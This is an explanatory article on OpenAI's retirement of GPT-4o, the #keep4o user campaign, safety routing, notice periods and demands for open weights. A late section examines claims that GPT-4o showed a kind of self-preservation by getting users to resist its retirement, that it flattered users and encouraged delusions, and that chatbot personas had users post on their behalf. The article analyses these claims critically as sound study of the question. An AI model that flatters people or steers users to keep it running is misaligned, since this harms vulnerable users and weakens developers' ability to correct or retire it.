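OpenAI also limited GPT-4o's role in emotional conversations while subscribers could still select it. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

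OpenAI trained ChatGPT's ordinary router partly on users' preferences, including when they switched models. The safety router put routing to a new use by overriding the user's choice of model because OpenAI thought another one would serve them better.

Later that month, GPT-4o users noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. Tibor Blaho, who studies the inner workings of AI apps, found that subjects such as sadness, depression and loneliness could trigger a switch to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", according to Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back*. Users objected that they had chosen GPT-4o and were getting another model without being told. Many adults also complained that OpenAI was treating them like children.

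Turley confirmed the switching in a post on X that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said OpenAI was testing it on "sensitive and emotional topics" and compared it to the way ChatGPT already sent harder questions to reasoning models. Each switch lasted for a single message, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. He added that OpenAI wanted to learn from real use before a wider rollout, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*.

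The objection about disclosure is at least half right. OpenAI had announced the general plan more than three weeks earlier, but The Decoder noted that the announcement had described the system as a safeguard for acute distress, while Turley's description covered emotional topics much more broadly. To find out which model was answering, users had to ask, and because the switch applied to one message at a time, they would have had to keep asking. Someone writing about a death in the family is unlikely to do that. A small label on each rerouted reply would have told users without removing the safeguard.

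A label would not have satisfied people who thought adults should be able to discuss their sadness with any model they liked. The case for overriding that choice is strong when someone may be in danger, since clinicians preferred the new GPT-5's replies in those conversations. It is weaker for ordinary loneliness, which is common and usually not an emergency. But Keeman and Keeman's lonely retiree did not start out in a crisis, and GPT-4o became worse at recognising distress as that conversation went on. A router that switched models only in an obvious emergency could therefore act too late.

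In December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching between models for people on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. Storyboard18 reported that this also removed the safeguard for sensitive conversations. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 Instant could now handle these conversations well enough. This argument didn't help people who wanted GPT-4o, because it depended on improvements in GPT-4o's replacement.

### Comparing benefit with harm

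The evidence for GPT-4o's benefits comes mostly from its users' own accounts. Many said it relieved their anxiety, helped with creative work or comforted them by making them feel understood. These accounts are some evidence of benefit, since people can often tell whether a conversation helped them that evening. People are less reliable judges of whether they would have been better off after a year with another model, or with more human company.

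Studies of other chatbots suggest that lasting benefits are possible. Wu cites interviews with 18 Replika users, who found their relationships with it rewarding and felt that it improved their wellbeing. Keeman and Keeman cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot called Woebot reduced symptoms of depression in young adults. But neither result necessarily applies to open-ended conversations with GPT-4o, because people who had a bad experience with Replika may have stopped using it before anyone could interview them, and Woebot delivered a form of cognitive behavioural therapy.

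A sound comparison would need to measure the same outcomes in people who used GPT-4o and similar people who used something else. Researchers could randomly assign adult volunteers to a model with GPT-4o's manner or a less flattering one, without telling them which, and follow them for at least several months. They would have to measure loneliness, symptoms, time spent with other people and the ability to make good decisions, as well as how much people liked the chatbot. They would also have to keep track of volunteers who stopped using the chatbot.

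Researchers can compare models without telling people which one they are using. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, did this in a double-blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. Evaluators can judge a model's manner after talking to it for an hour or two, but a test that short can't show how months of attachment affect a person.

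Even a large trial would probably miss the rarest harms. If a model caused a severe crisis in one of every 100,000 users, a trial of 10,000 users would have about a 90% chance of recording none. Among 800 million users, the same rate would mean 8,000 crises. To find harms this rare, researchers would need access to company records, with strong privacy protection, and a way to investigate individual cases. OpenAI could already do some of this work by following up the groups from its past A/B tests.

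Someone would then have to decide how to weigh modest comfort for many people against severe harm to a few, which no trial can settle. The answer may also differ between new and existing users. A new user is choosing between two chatbots, but someone who has relied on GPT-4o for a year can be harmed by losing it. A trial with new users could show that OpenAI shouldn't build such a model again, but not how to take GPT-4o away from people already attached to it.

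## The February 2026 retirement and the campaign since

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Posts under #keep4o reached their highest level of the campaign, but OpenAI kept to its date. Since then, supporters have gradually reduced their demands to asking that OpenAI at least not delete the model. OpenAI has meanwhile set a date for shutting down the last versions that developers can use.

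### Fifteen days' notice

Altman had assured subscribers in August that they would get plenty of notice, but they got 15 days. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) recalled his assurance when it reported subscribers' first angry reactions. Developers had 91 days to stop using chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version of the same continually updated model.

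In a livestreamed OpenAI question session in late October, questions about GPT-4o far outnumbered all others. Altman said the model was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults, at least for now, according to the Wall Street Journal story in To Vima.

The campaigners' *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) attributes a firmer promise to Altman. It quotes him as saying there were "no plans to sunset 4o" and says he answered "Yes" when asked whether adults would get the older models back without rerouting. A month later, VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that OpenAI had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

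The movement believes OpenAI deliberately deceived people to keep them subscribed over the holidays. These remarks don't prove that, because OpenAI may have had no retirement schedule in November and made one in January. But the suspicion isn't absurd, because OpenAI had already decided in November to stop selling chatgpt-4o-latest, the version in the app, in mid-February. It would be odd if nobody at the company had discussed whether to keep running it only for ChatGPT.

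### Declining use and the risk of harm

OpenAI said it chose the timing because its newer models now had the improvements that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and because the vast majority of use was on GPT-5.2, with just 0.1% of users choosing GPT-4o on a given day. It added that retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use. The announcement did not mention any danger to users.

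The Journal also reported that safety was one of several reasons for the retirement, citing anonymous people briefed on the decision. They said OpenAI officials had explained in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* summarises this as OpenAI being "unable to contain" the harm, which is a stronger claim than the Journal's sources made.

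Their account is plausible because the legal risk was growing. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. The plaintiffs' lawyers credit the lawsuits with pushing the company to act, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model in the world's most popular chatbot for well over a year, so it would probably appear in most such cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

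OpenAI's actions only partly fit the safety explanation. If its officials considered the model hard to control, it is strange that they kept it available to subscribers for six months and continued selling the 2024 snapshots to developers. They may have worried mainly about long, intimate conversations in the app. They may also have avoided citing safety publicly because the plaintiffs could have quoted it in court, but nobody has reported that.

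Removing the model could also endanger people. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and that he cried when he heard about the retirement. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who had a persona called Jayce, feared that distress over the model's removal could lead to suicides. OpenAI said it had consulted its council of wellbeing experts about supporting attached users, but two weeks was a short time to provide any support. It also published a help page acknowledging that the change could be upsetting.

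### How many people 0.1% is

OpenAI did not say what total it had used to calculate the 0.1%, and journalists converted it into different numbers of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, used an estimate of 100 million daily users and got about 100,000. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) used ChatGPT's weekly total of 800 million users and got 800,000.

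Since the figure describes what people chose "each day", daily users are the more natural total. But 100 million is too low if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. A weekly user is active on at least one day of the week, so there must be at least 800 million visits over seven days, counting each person once per day. That makes an average of at least 114 million people a day. In general, if weekly users are active on *d* days a week on average,

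daily users = 800 million × d / 7

| Average days of use per week | Daily users | 0.1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the minimum) | 114 million | 114,000 |
| 3 | 343 million | 343,000 |
| 5 | 571 million | 571,000 |
| 7 (the maximum) | 800 million | 800,000 |

The true number was therefore probably in the hundreds of thousands, as the Journal also wrote. The weekly number may have been higher. If 343,000 people chose GPT-4o on an average day and each did so three days a week, about 800,000 people chose it each week.

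Campaigners had two objections to the percentage itself. The first was that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. In its press release, the movement accused OpenAI of "denominator inflation", or making the share look tiny by including hundreds of millions of people without access in the total.

They are right that this matters. Only paying users could choose the model, so the share of them who did is 0.1% divided by the share of all users who pay. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give that second share, but if it was 5%, 2% of paying users chose GPT-4o each day. That is 20 times the published figure, though still a small minority. GPT-4o would have attracted a tenth of paying users only if just 1% of ChatGPT's users were paying.

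The other objection was that OpenAI had steered people away from GPT-4o. The petition *Save GPT-4o* says ChatGPT had been switching users to GPT-5 models for months, so they had to switch back by hand, and calls this "forced migration". The Journal confirms part of this, reporting that subscribers had to select GPT-4o in a submenu for every new chat. Some people who preferred it must have forgotten or given up. Others may have left because the model no longer behaved as it used to. One longtime customer quoted by Nairametrics complained that GPT-4o now flagged even conversations about Airbnb.

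Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many people these obstacles discouraged. If only one in three subscribers who preferred GPT-4o selected it on a given day, then under the same assumption about paying users, 6% of subscribers would have preferred it, or 0.3% of all users. Even with generous corrections, OpenAI's claim that the vast majority had moved on is almost certainly true.

The objections are stronger against the idea that low use meant low demand. OpenAI had promised in August to watch usage before deciding how long to keep GPT-4o, but it controlled who could use the model, how easy it was to find and which messages it answered. The movement also claims that OpenAI left bugs unfixed to drive people away, but it offers no evidence of intent. Before August 2025, GPT-4o had itself benefited from being the default, and most people who used it had never chosen it.

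### Why the second protest failed

In August, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for everyone on the same day it launched a new model with a broken router and tight limits, so people with quite different complaints protested together. By February, OpenAI had dealt with most of those complaints, and only subscribers who still deliberately chose one of the old models lost anything when OpenAI retired them on 13 February.

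OpenAI also could not claim to be surprised by the reaction this time. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that staff had worked on how to announce the retirement respectfully because they expected some users to be upset. The company had learned from the size of the reaction in August, and had presumably decided before the February announcement to go ahead despite the anger.

The campaigners got Altman's attention when he appeared live on the TBPN podcast on 6 February. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Altman didn't discuss the retirement, but said that relationships with chatbots were now something "we got to worry about more".

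His answer points to a difficulty the campaign never overcame. In August, OpenAI could treat grief over GPT-4o as a sign that it had handled a product change badly. After months of lawsuits and reports of delusions, the same grief could look like evidence that the model was bad for people. When users posted videos of themselves crying to argue for keeping GPT-4o, many viewers saw a reason to remove it.

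Some campaigners therefore tried to show that the model helped people. Their press release describes a survey of 604 users in which 75% said GPT-4o had increased their contact with other people and 1% said their social lives had got worse. Of those who used the model as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapist viewed this positively.

These results are worth following up, but they can't establish that GPT-4o helped most of its users. Campaigners ran the survey, respondents reported on their own lives, and there was no comparison group. The survey also found that GPT-5.2 met the accessibility needs of 0% of respondents. Such an extreme result suggests that the survey mainly reached people who had already rejected the newer models.

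The press release also overstates Lai's study of the August posts. It says people deprived of choice are twice as likely to join the resistance, but Lai found only that posts about losing a choice mentioned rights almost twice as often as other posts. Errors like this made it easier for OpenAI and the press to ignore the movement's better points, such as the one about the 0.1%.

The campaigners threatened to cancel their subscriptions together on 13 February unless OpenAI met their demands by the night before. There is no public count of how many did. If 114,000 to 800,000 people paying $20 a month all left, OpenAI would lose $2.3 million to $16 million a month. The movement puts the company's losses in the first half of 2025 at $13.5 billion. Six months without these subscribers would have cost at most $96 million, or about 0.7% of that.

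The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion*, relaying a Wired report, says supporters in China wrote to Microsoft and SoftBank, which had more leverage as investors in OpenAI. These supporters need special software to get around the country's block on ChatGPT. The investors would have had to weigh the letters against 13 lawsuits.

Relations with OpenAI worsened the day after the announcement, when, according to the press release, an OpenAI employee publicly invited people to a "4o Funeral Celebration", to be held on a San Francisco beach on the day of the removal. The invitation was presumably a joke, but people were posting about real grief at the time, and the movement added a public apology to its demands.

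### From access to preservation

The campaign continued after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes how the campaigners' demands shrank over 14 months. In August 2025, they asked for GPT-4o back and got it, which QbitAI counts as the movement's only victory. In September, they asked OpenAI to stop answering their messages with other models. In February 2026, they asked for open weights, and by July they were asking OpenAI to at least not delete the model.

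The order is a little too neat, because supporters rarely dropped an old demand when they made a new one, even as they lost hope in the larger ones. In the February press release, GPT-4o's return was still the first demand and its weights were the second. *Save GPT-4o*, launched on 2 February, already included a request not to delete the model.

The largest petition, which began in April 2025, months before the first removal, still asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and the API. It had nearly 21,000 signatures just after the retirement, according to TechRadar's *« On l’a perdu »* (2026), and 23,930 on 11 October. It gained about 2,900 signatures in those eight months, or 12 a day, so people were still signing, but more slowly than before the retirement.

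*Save GPT-4o* had only 472 signatures by October, about 2% of the main petition's total. Support for open weights was broader than this, since several petitions asked for them and split the signatures. The gap still makes sense, because most people who missed GPT-4o wanted to use it in an app, and the weights alone would not have let them do that.

On 28 February, just over 30 people held a vigil for GPT-4o outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They brought placards and several hundred paper cranes, and put up messages from users describing how the model had helped them in daily life.

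### The case for open weights

In late July 2026, a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, publicly asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and change them. That version was roughly the one people had lost in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had never sold it as a dated snapshot.

The coalition based its argument on GPT-4o's system card, the safety report OpenAI published in August 2024. In it, OpenAI rated the model's risk as low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy (the ability to act on its own in dangerous ways), so the coalition saw no safety reason to withhold the model.

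The ratings are correct but incomplete. In the same report, OpenAI rated a fourth kind of risk, persuasion, as "borderline medium". Of the four, persuasion is the closest to what people later feared about GPT-4o. The report also came out seven months before the version that the coalition wants, and its ratings did not cover flattery or encouragement of delusions, such as agreeing with someone who believes they are being followed.

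Releasing the weights would also remove safeguards that OpenAI can apply only while it runs the model. OpenAI could not route a message about suicide to another model, check a user's age or withdraw a version that turned out to be harmful. Anyone could retrain the model to be more flattering. If OpenAI's officials thought they could not contain GPT-4o's harm inside ChatGPT, they had good reason not to release the weights.

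But there are also good arguments for release. Researchers could examine how the model comforted or misled people, which will become much harder once OpenAI stops serving it. Companies have published large models before. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released the 314 billion parameters of Grok-1 in March 2024 and those of Grok-2.5 in August 2025.

Few supporters could run GPT-4o at home even if OpenAI released it. OpenAI has not published its size, and the petition's estimate of 200 to 500 billion parameters is a guess. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take up 400 to 1,000 gigabytes. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need 100 to 250 gigabytes, more memory than an ordinary computer has. Most people would therefore have to pay a company to run it for them, but unlike now, another company could take over if that one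 closed.

On 7 October, a longtime supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed a general rule that OpenAI release the weights of models it retires. OpenAI could keep its training data and methods secret. BlueBeba accused OpenAI of treating GPT-4o as too outdated to keep but too valuable to share. Those positions may be compatible. OpenAI says ChatGPT's voice and image features use a base model similar to GPT-4o's, so publishing the old text model might reveal a good deal about products it still sells.

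The smallest request is for OpenAI to say whether it keeps or deletes the weights of retired models. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer writes, "I am not asking for access. I am asking for disclosure." Storing GPT-4o's weights would cost almost nothing, since even at the highest estimate of the model's size, they would fit on one large hard drive. The lawsuits may also require OpenAI to keep the model for now as possible evidence. According to QbitAI, the company had not responded to the campaign's requests about the weights as of October.

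### What remains in the API

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were building their own versions of GPT-4o through the API before the removal. They could use the version they knew, chatgpt-4o-latest, only briefly before OpenAI shut it down on 17 February. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.1's chat version as a replacement, then shut that down five months later.

The fixed snapshots from 2024 stayed in the API longer, but fans told Wired that the model left there was less communicative than the one they had lost. OpenAI shut down the first snapshot, from May 2024, on 23 October 2026 and will shut down the other two on 14 January 2027. Versions of GPT-4o that developers customised with further training stop working when the snapshot they were built on is shut down.

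Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave 92 days' notice for the last two snapshots, about half of what its policy promises, and did not explain the shorter period. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, is cheaper, but by default it reasons before answering, which can make it slower. Switching is mainly a technical chore for a company with a customer service bot, but it is the third loss in 18 months for someone who has rebuilt a companion on the November 2024 snapshot.

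After January, people will have to imitate GPT-4o with other models. *Open Source GPT-4o* promises guides for doing so, including one for a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on many home computers. Such a model can learn some of GPT-4o's phrases from old conversations, but it has much less capacity, so it is unlikely to respond as well in new ones.

### How OpenAI has retired other models

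According to its release notes, OpenAI has given ChatGPT users more notice of some later retirements. The table compares the notice it gave for several models in the app and the API.

| Model | Service | Announced | Removal | Days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
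| GPT-4o, final removal | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-4o, first snapshot | API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 |
| GPT-4o, last two snapshots | API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

OpenAI announced the retirements of GPT-4.5 and o3 together and described both as models with limited use, but didn't explain why o3's users got three times as much notice as GPT-4.5's. It has published a minimum notice period for developers but not for ChatGPT users, and 90 days hasn't become the standard either. In November 2026, OpenAI gave less than six weeks' notice that it would retire Standard Voice, which it had decided to keep the year before.

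Users have also asked OpenAI to preserve other models. The petition *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models by Open-Sourcing GPT-4o and GPT-5.1* asks for the weights of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had made warmer partly for people who liked GPT-4o, as well as those of GPT-4o itself. On OpenAI's developer forum, people have asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until another model truly behaves like it, to keep two speech models because "familiar voices matter", and to release the weights of the video generator Sora 2. Most of these threads have only a few replies, so they show that the idea has spread to other products but aren't evidence of a new mass movement.

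Anthropic has promised more than OpenAI. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly or uses widely inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Before it retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, asks whether it has any preferences about future models, and records the answers.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. In its interview, the model had expressed a wish to continue writing, and a few weeks later the company gave it a blog. QbitAI suggested that OpenAI learn from this.

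Anthropic has promised to preserve all its public models, but not to keep all of them available. A retired Claude model could therefore return one day, but until then a person who misses it can't talk to it. OpenAI could make the same promise about GPT-4o cheaply and without putting anyone at risk. Offering the model to subscribers indefinitely, as Anthropic has so far done with Opus 3, would be much harder because OpenAI's own officials considered GPT-4o difficult to make safe.

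## Can a model last longer because its users defend it?

User protests in August 2025 kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for roughly another six months. Some people worry that if users defend the models they are attached to and developers give in, the models that create the strongest attachment will tend to last longest, whether or not the attachment is good for anyone. This can happen even if the models have no goals of their own.

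### The selection argument

The argument follows the logic of natural selection and depends on three conditions:

- Models differ in how much attachment they create.
- Attachment affects which models a company keeps.
- Later models inherit the traits that create attachment.

A model can outlast others even if later models inherit nothing from it. But if developers designed each new model's manner from scratch, the effect would not carry over to later models or build up over time.

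The breeder's equation, from the study of inheritance in plants and animals, shows how the conditions combine:

R = H × S

S is how far the kept models' average on some trait exceeds the average of all the models. H is the share of that difference that their successors inherit, and R is the resulting change in the average. As an invented example, suppose ten models average 5 out of 10 for creating attachment, and a company keeps four that average 6 and bases its next models on them. S is then 1. If H is 0.3, R is 0.3 and the next generation averages 5.3. After ten such rounds, the average is 8. If the ten models were all alike, or if the company ignored attachment, S would be about zero and the average would stay near 5.

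The same calculation applies to a model that people defend because it helps them, so it is a reason to worry only if people also become attached partly because of traits that harm them. In *AI Craziness* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a model with GPT-4o's good traits and without its bad ones is clearly possible but would be extremely difficult to make, because the traits that make GPT-4o unsafe are also the reasons people want it. Existing tests of warmth and flattery suggest that the two often go together, but that developers can separate them at least partly.

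### Where the warning came from

The best-known critic of GPT-4o's defenders is roon, an OpenAI employee who wrote on X on 6 November 2025, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." An aligned model is, roughly, one that reliably acts as its developers intend and in people's interests. Wu records the wording of the deleted post and confirms roon's employer from the signatory list of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 document whose signatories had to prove where they worked.

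The idea of selection comes from VentureBeat's account of roon's view and doesn't appear in his post. VentureBeat reported that he apologised for his phrasing but stood by his reasoning. According to its summary, he saw the movement as evidence of the problem because GPT-4o catered to people so well that, in the reporter's words, it "shaped their behavior in ways that resisted its own retirement".

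VentureBeat also described "a kind of emergent self-preservation", but explained that this did not mean the model was literally acting for itself. It called the mechanism a "loyalty loop", in which people used GPT-4o more because it pleased and soothed them, and the more they used it, the more likely they were to argue for keeping it.

The VentureBeat article attributes this idea to "some researchers" but names only roon. In March 2026, Keeman and Keeman wrote in their clinical study that "one researcher" had warned that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to "actively oppose its deprecation". They cite the VentureBeat article, so the researcher is almost certainly roon, and both sources are probably reporting one person's opinion. That opinion may still be right, but neither source measured whether GPT-4o had this effect.

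Roon also saw a case for the model. According to Mowshowitz, Roon received many messages from extremely depressed people who said that talking to a chatbot, almost always GPT-4o, kept them from "an even darker place". Roon thought this was probably good unless it replaced something better in the long term, which he said nobody could determine from afar.

### Letters that GPT-4o may have written

Roon had been uneasy since the first campaign. Kellogg (2025), in *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*, reproduces posts from that August in which roon says he received private messages asking for GPT-4o's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o". Another X user, kache, replied that the scary thing was that 4o hadn't written them.

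Kache may have been joking, but people who talk to a chatbot every day could pick up its phrases. The timing also makes roon's claim less certain. Many people had just lost GPT-4o, so they could write a message with it only through the API or an account that still had it or had already regained it. Some of the messages could have come from GPT-5 or from people who wrote that way themselves. Roon did not publish them, so outsiders can't check.

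Even if GPT-4o wrote every one of the letters, this would not show that it was trying to survive. People often ask ChatGPT to write letters, and campaigners who weren't confident in English had an obvious reason to. A sycophantic model would probably be just as encouraging about a letter cancelling a subscription. Still, someone who is unsure whether to protest may be more likely to do it after a chatbot has called the idea brave and drafted the petition. An agreeable model would then have an advantage over a more critical one, even without any goal of its own.

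Mowshowitz thinks that repeatedly posting GPT-4o's output word for word is a sign that a user is under its influence. He thinks this applies to some of the people who wanted to keep the model, but not to most.

Investigations of online forums have found people who speak publicly for a chatbot. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds or even thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to learn what chatbots were doing with users who seemed to have lost touch with reality. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a version of the same investigation, describes people posting on behalf of AIs that claim to be sentient and are preoccupied with "The Spiral" and recursion. *Persona Parasitology* compares these personas to parasites that spread between users and models, but acknowledges important differences from biology.

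This work makes it more believable that some users campaigned on behalf of a persona that had asked them to. However, Lopez was looking for strange cases, so her search can't show how common such cases were among people who posted under #keep4o.

### Whether attachment kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT

Models differ in how much protest their removal causes. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, but wrote in its notice that GPT-4o "deserves special context".

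It is less clear that the models' traits explain the difference. In Keeman and Keeman's tests, o4-mini scored as well as GPT-4o for empathy, yet no comparable user movement formed around it. They suggest this is because o4-mini was mainly for developers, so few ordinary users saw its best replies. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for well over a year, and even a moderately appealing model might gain many devoted users in that time.

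Exposure is probably not the whole explanation, since people also mourned Claude 3, which had a much smaller audience. Platformer reported that one speaker at its funeral said, "Maybe everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet." Separating the effect of a model's traits from that of its exposure would require knowing what share of each model's regular users became attached to it, and nobody has published those figures.

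The evidence on whether user attachment affects which models stay is mixed. OpenAI removed all four models in this table on 7 August 2025 and later returned them to at least some subscribers.

| Model | Who got it back | Final removal from ChatGPT | Days after 7 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All paid plans | 13 February 2026 | 190 |
| GPT-4.1 | Paid plans | 13 February 2026 | 190 |
| GPT-4.5 | The Pro plan | 27 June 2026 | 324 |
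| o3 | Paid plans | 26 August 2026 | 384 |

GPT-4o had by far the largest campaign, but OpenAI retired it on 13 February, 194 days before o3. OpenAI also retired GPT-5 that day, 190 days after launching it to replace GPT-4o. The date therefore looks like part of a broader retirement of models, even if concerns about GPT-4o also played a role.

The comparison is an imperfect test of the argument. The other three models may have returned partly because of the protest over GPT-4o, in which case GPT-4o's users protected them too. GPT-4o also faced lawsuits and safety concerns that might have led OpenAI to retire it in autumn 2025 if nobody had defended it. Attachment probably both helped and hurt its chances of staying available, since the long, intimate conversations that made people loyal were also the kind that worried OpenAI.

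The protest's clearest effect was GPT-4o's return in August, which gave subscribers about 185 to 188 extra days with the model, not counting the days they were without it. GPT-4o had already stopped being the default when the campaign began, so something else must explain most of its long life.

There is even less evidence that attachment can build up from one model to the next. OpenAI credited GPT-4o's users for the warmer models it released in late 2025, but it later made the default more restrained. It retired GPT-5.1, the first model it says those users helped shape, after 119 days in ChatGPT, according to the retirement date on its help page. OpenAI also tests its models for emotional reliance, which works against the traits that the selection argument expects to spread.

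GPT-4o's traits could also survive without OpenAI's help. Quiroz-Gutierrez found users building their own versions of GPT-4o to preserve its manner, and later models may learn from GPT-4o replies that people have posted online. Nobody has shown that either route has made users more attached to a successor.

### Customers with reasons of their own

The campaign can also be seen as customers complaining about a company's decision. Lai compares it with #DeleteFacebook, #SaveTikTok and the Reddit blackouts, in which people used online platforms to protest how they were run. A popular café also has a loyalty loop, since people who like it go there often and sign a petition when the landlord wants to close it. Nobody takes this as evidence that the café controls its customers.

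Some users find the talk of influence insulting. Kore, a GPT-4o admirer quoted by Mowshowitz, said that calling attached users "zombies" who are "mind controlled" was dehumanising and an excuse to dismiss them. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum defending another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, complains that OpenAI ignored detailed accounts of GPT-4o's benefits and then treated the users as unhealthy. The post calls this paternalism and says that it pushes aside older, disabled and neurodivergent people, among others.

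This anger has a good logical point behind it. If defending a model counts as proof that the model has influenced you, no reason you give can count against the theory. A complaint can also be justified wherever the preference behind it came from. A novelist may have grown fond of GPT-4o because it flattered her, and still be right that she lost months of work on her prompts when OpenAI removed it.

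Users can't always tell how a model's flattery affects them, so their complaints about losing it are most convincing when other people can check the facts, as with lost work, short notice or a broken promise.

The selection argument doesn't require these customers to be irrational. People with excellent reasons for keeping a model could protect it just as effectively as the same number of people it had flattered, though their reasons matter for whether the result is a problem.

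### What a developer may owe attached users

Some people go further and argue that users' ties to a model give its developer duties. The most widely supported is a duty to give notice before removing the model. Platformer proposes several months' notice, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz, who thinks GPT-4o is unhealthy for most of its users, also wanted them to have fair warning. He wrote that OpenAI should either let people who choose GPT-4o actually use it or announce an end date and remove it.

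This duty applies even if the attachment is unhealthy. If OpenAI encourages people to build part of their lives around a service, it can foresee that a sudden withdrawal will hurt them, and it has even more reason to be careful with those who are vulnerable.

In *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user says the company assured them in writing in June 2025 that GPT-4o would stay available after GPT-5 arrived. There is no public confirmation of this. If it is true, the user had a good claim even without any emotional bond, because a promise can create a further duty.

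Keeping a model available requires more from a company. The petition *Save 4o from being deprecated by OpenAI* argues that keeping the model as an option "respects these bonds". A campaign website, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, proposes that subscribers pay extra for a "legacy tier" with a daily limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit could be, for example, 50,000 tokens a day for the basic version and 200,000 for the premium one.

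GPT-4o's API prices give a rough idea of the cost. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A basic subscriber who used the full allowance for 30 days would use 1.5 million tokens, worth $3.75 to $15 depending on the mix of input and output. The premium allowance would be worth $15 to $60. A fee could therefore plausibly cover the computing, but it would not reduce the risk that some conversations harm people.

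Others think users should have to agree to the removal. Luo and Chen Ying Claude (2026), whom Wu cites, call the discontinuation of a model a form of "dispossession" and argue that existing law and ethics don't deal adequately with such losses. If every user had to agree, a single user could keep a model running forever. A more workable version would let people choose when to switch within a fixed period. OpenAI already does something similar for organisations, which can turn on some older models for a "limited transition period", according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

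If developers had to preserve any model with enough devoted users, they would have a reason to make models that users become strongly attached to. Giving every model the same notice period before retirement would protect users without favoring the models that create the most attachment.

### The company still decides

OpenAI made the decision both times. It restored GPT-4o without promising to keep it, and retired it when the protest was loudest. It may also have had commercial reasons to move users to newer models. In November 2025, GPT-4o's input price in the API was twice that of the newer GPT-5.1, although the output price was the same. Prices don't necessarily reflect OpenAI's costs, but these suggest that GPT-4o was not cheap to run.

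*The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written with AI assistance, also blames OpenAI's choices for GPT-4o's behaviour. Its main example is the April 2025 update, which flattered users. The post and the New York Times name different teams as the source of the warnings about the update, but the post's point holds in either case because people at OpenAI chose that version. Describing what followed as self-preservation by the model can distract from their responsibility.

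This doesn't refute the selection argument, however, because selection would happen through a company's choices. A developer that follows its revenue will tend to keep the models people pay for, and attached users may be especially willing to pay. But the developer can also decide that keeping a model is too risky, as OpenAI apparently did in February 2026.

### How to tell the explanations apart

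Selection by users, deliberate self-preservation and a commercial choice can all end with a model staying online. They should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that exists |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by users | Across many models, those with more attached users last longer than others of similar cost, age and popularity, and their successors share the relevant traits | One reversal after a protest, followed by a retirement on the same day as less popular models |
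| Deliberate self-preservation by the model | The model pushes users to defend it, including those who want it gone | Claims about messages that GPT-4o wrote, but no controlled test |
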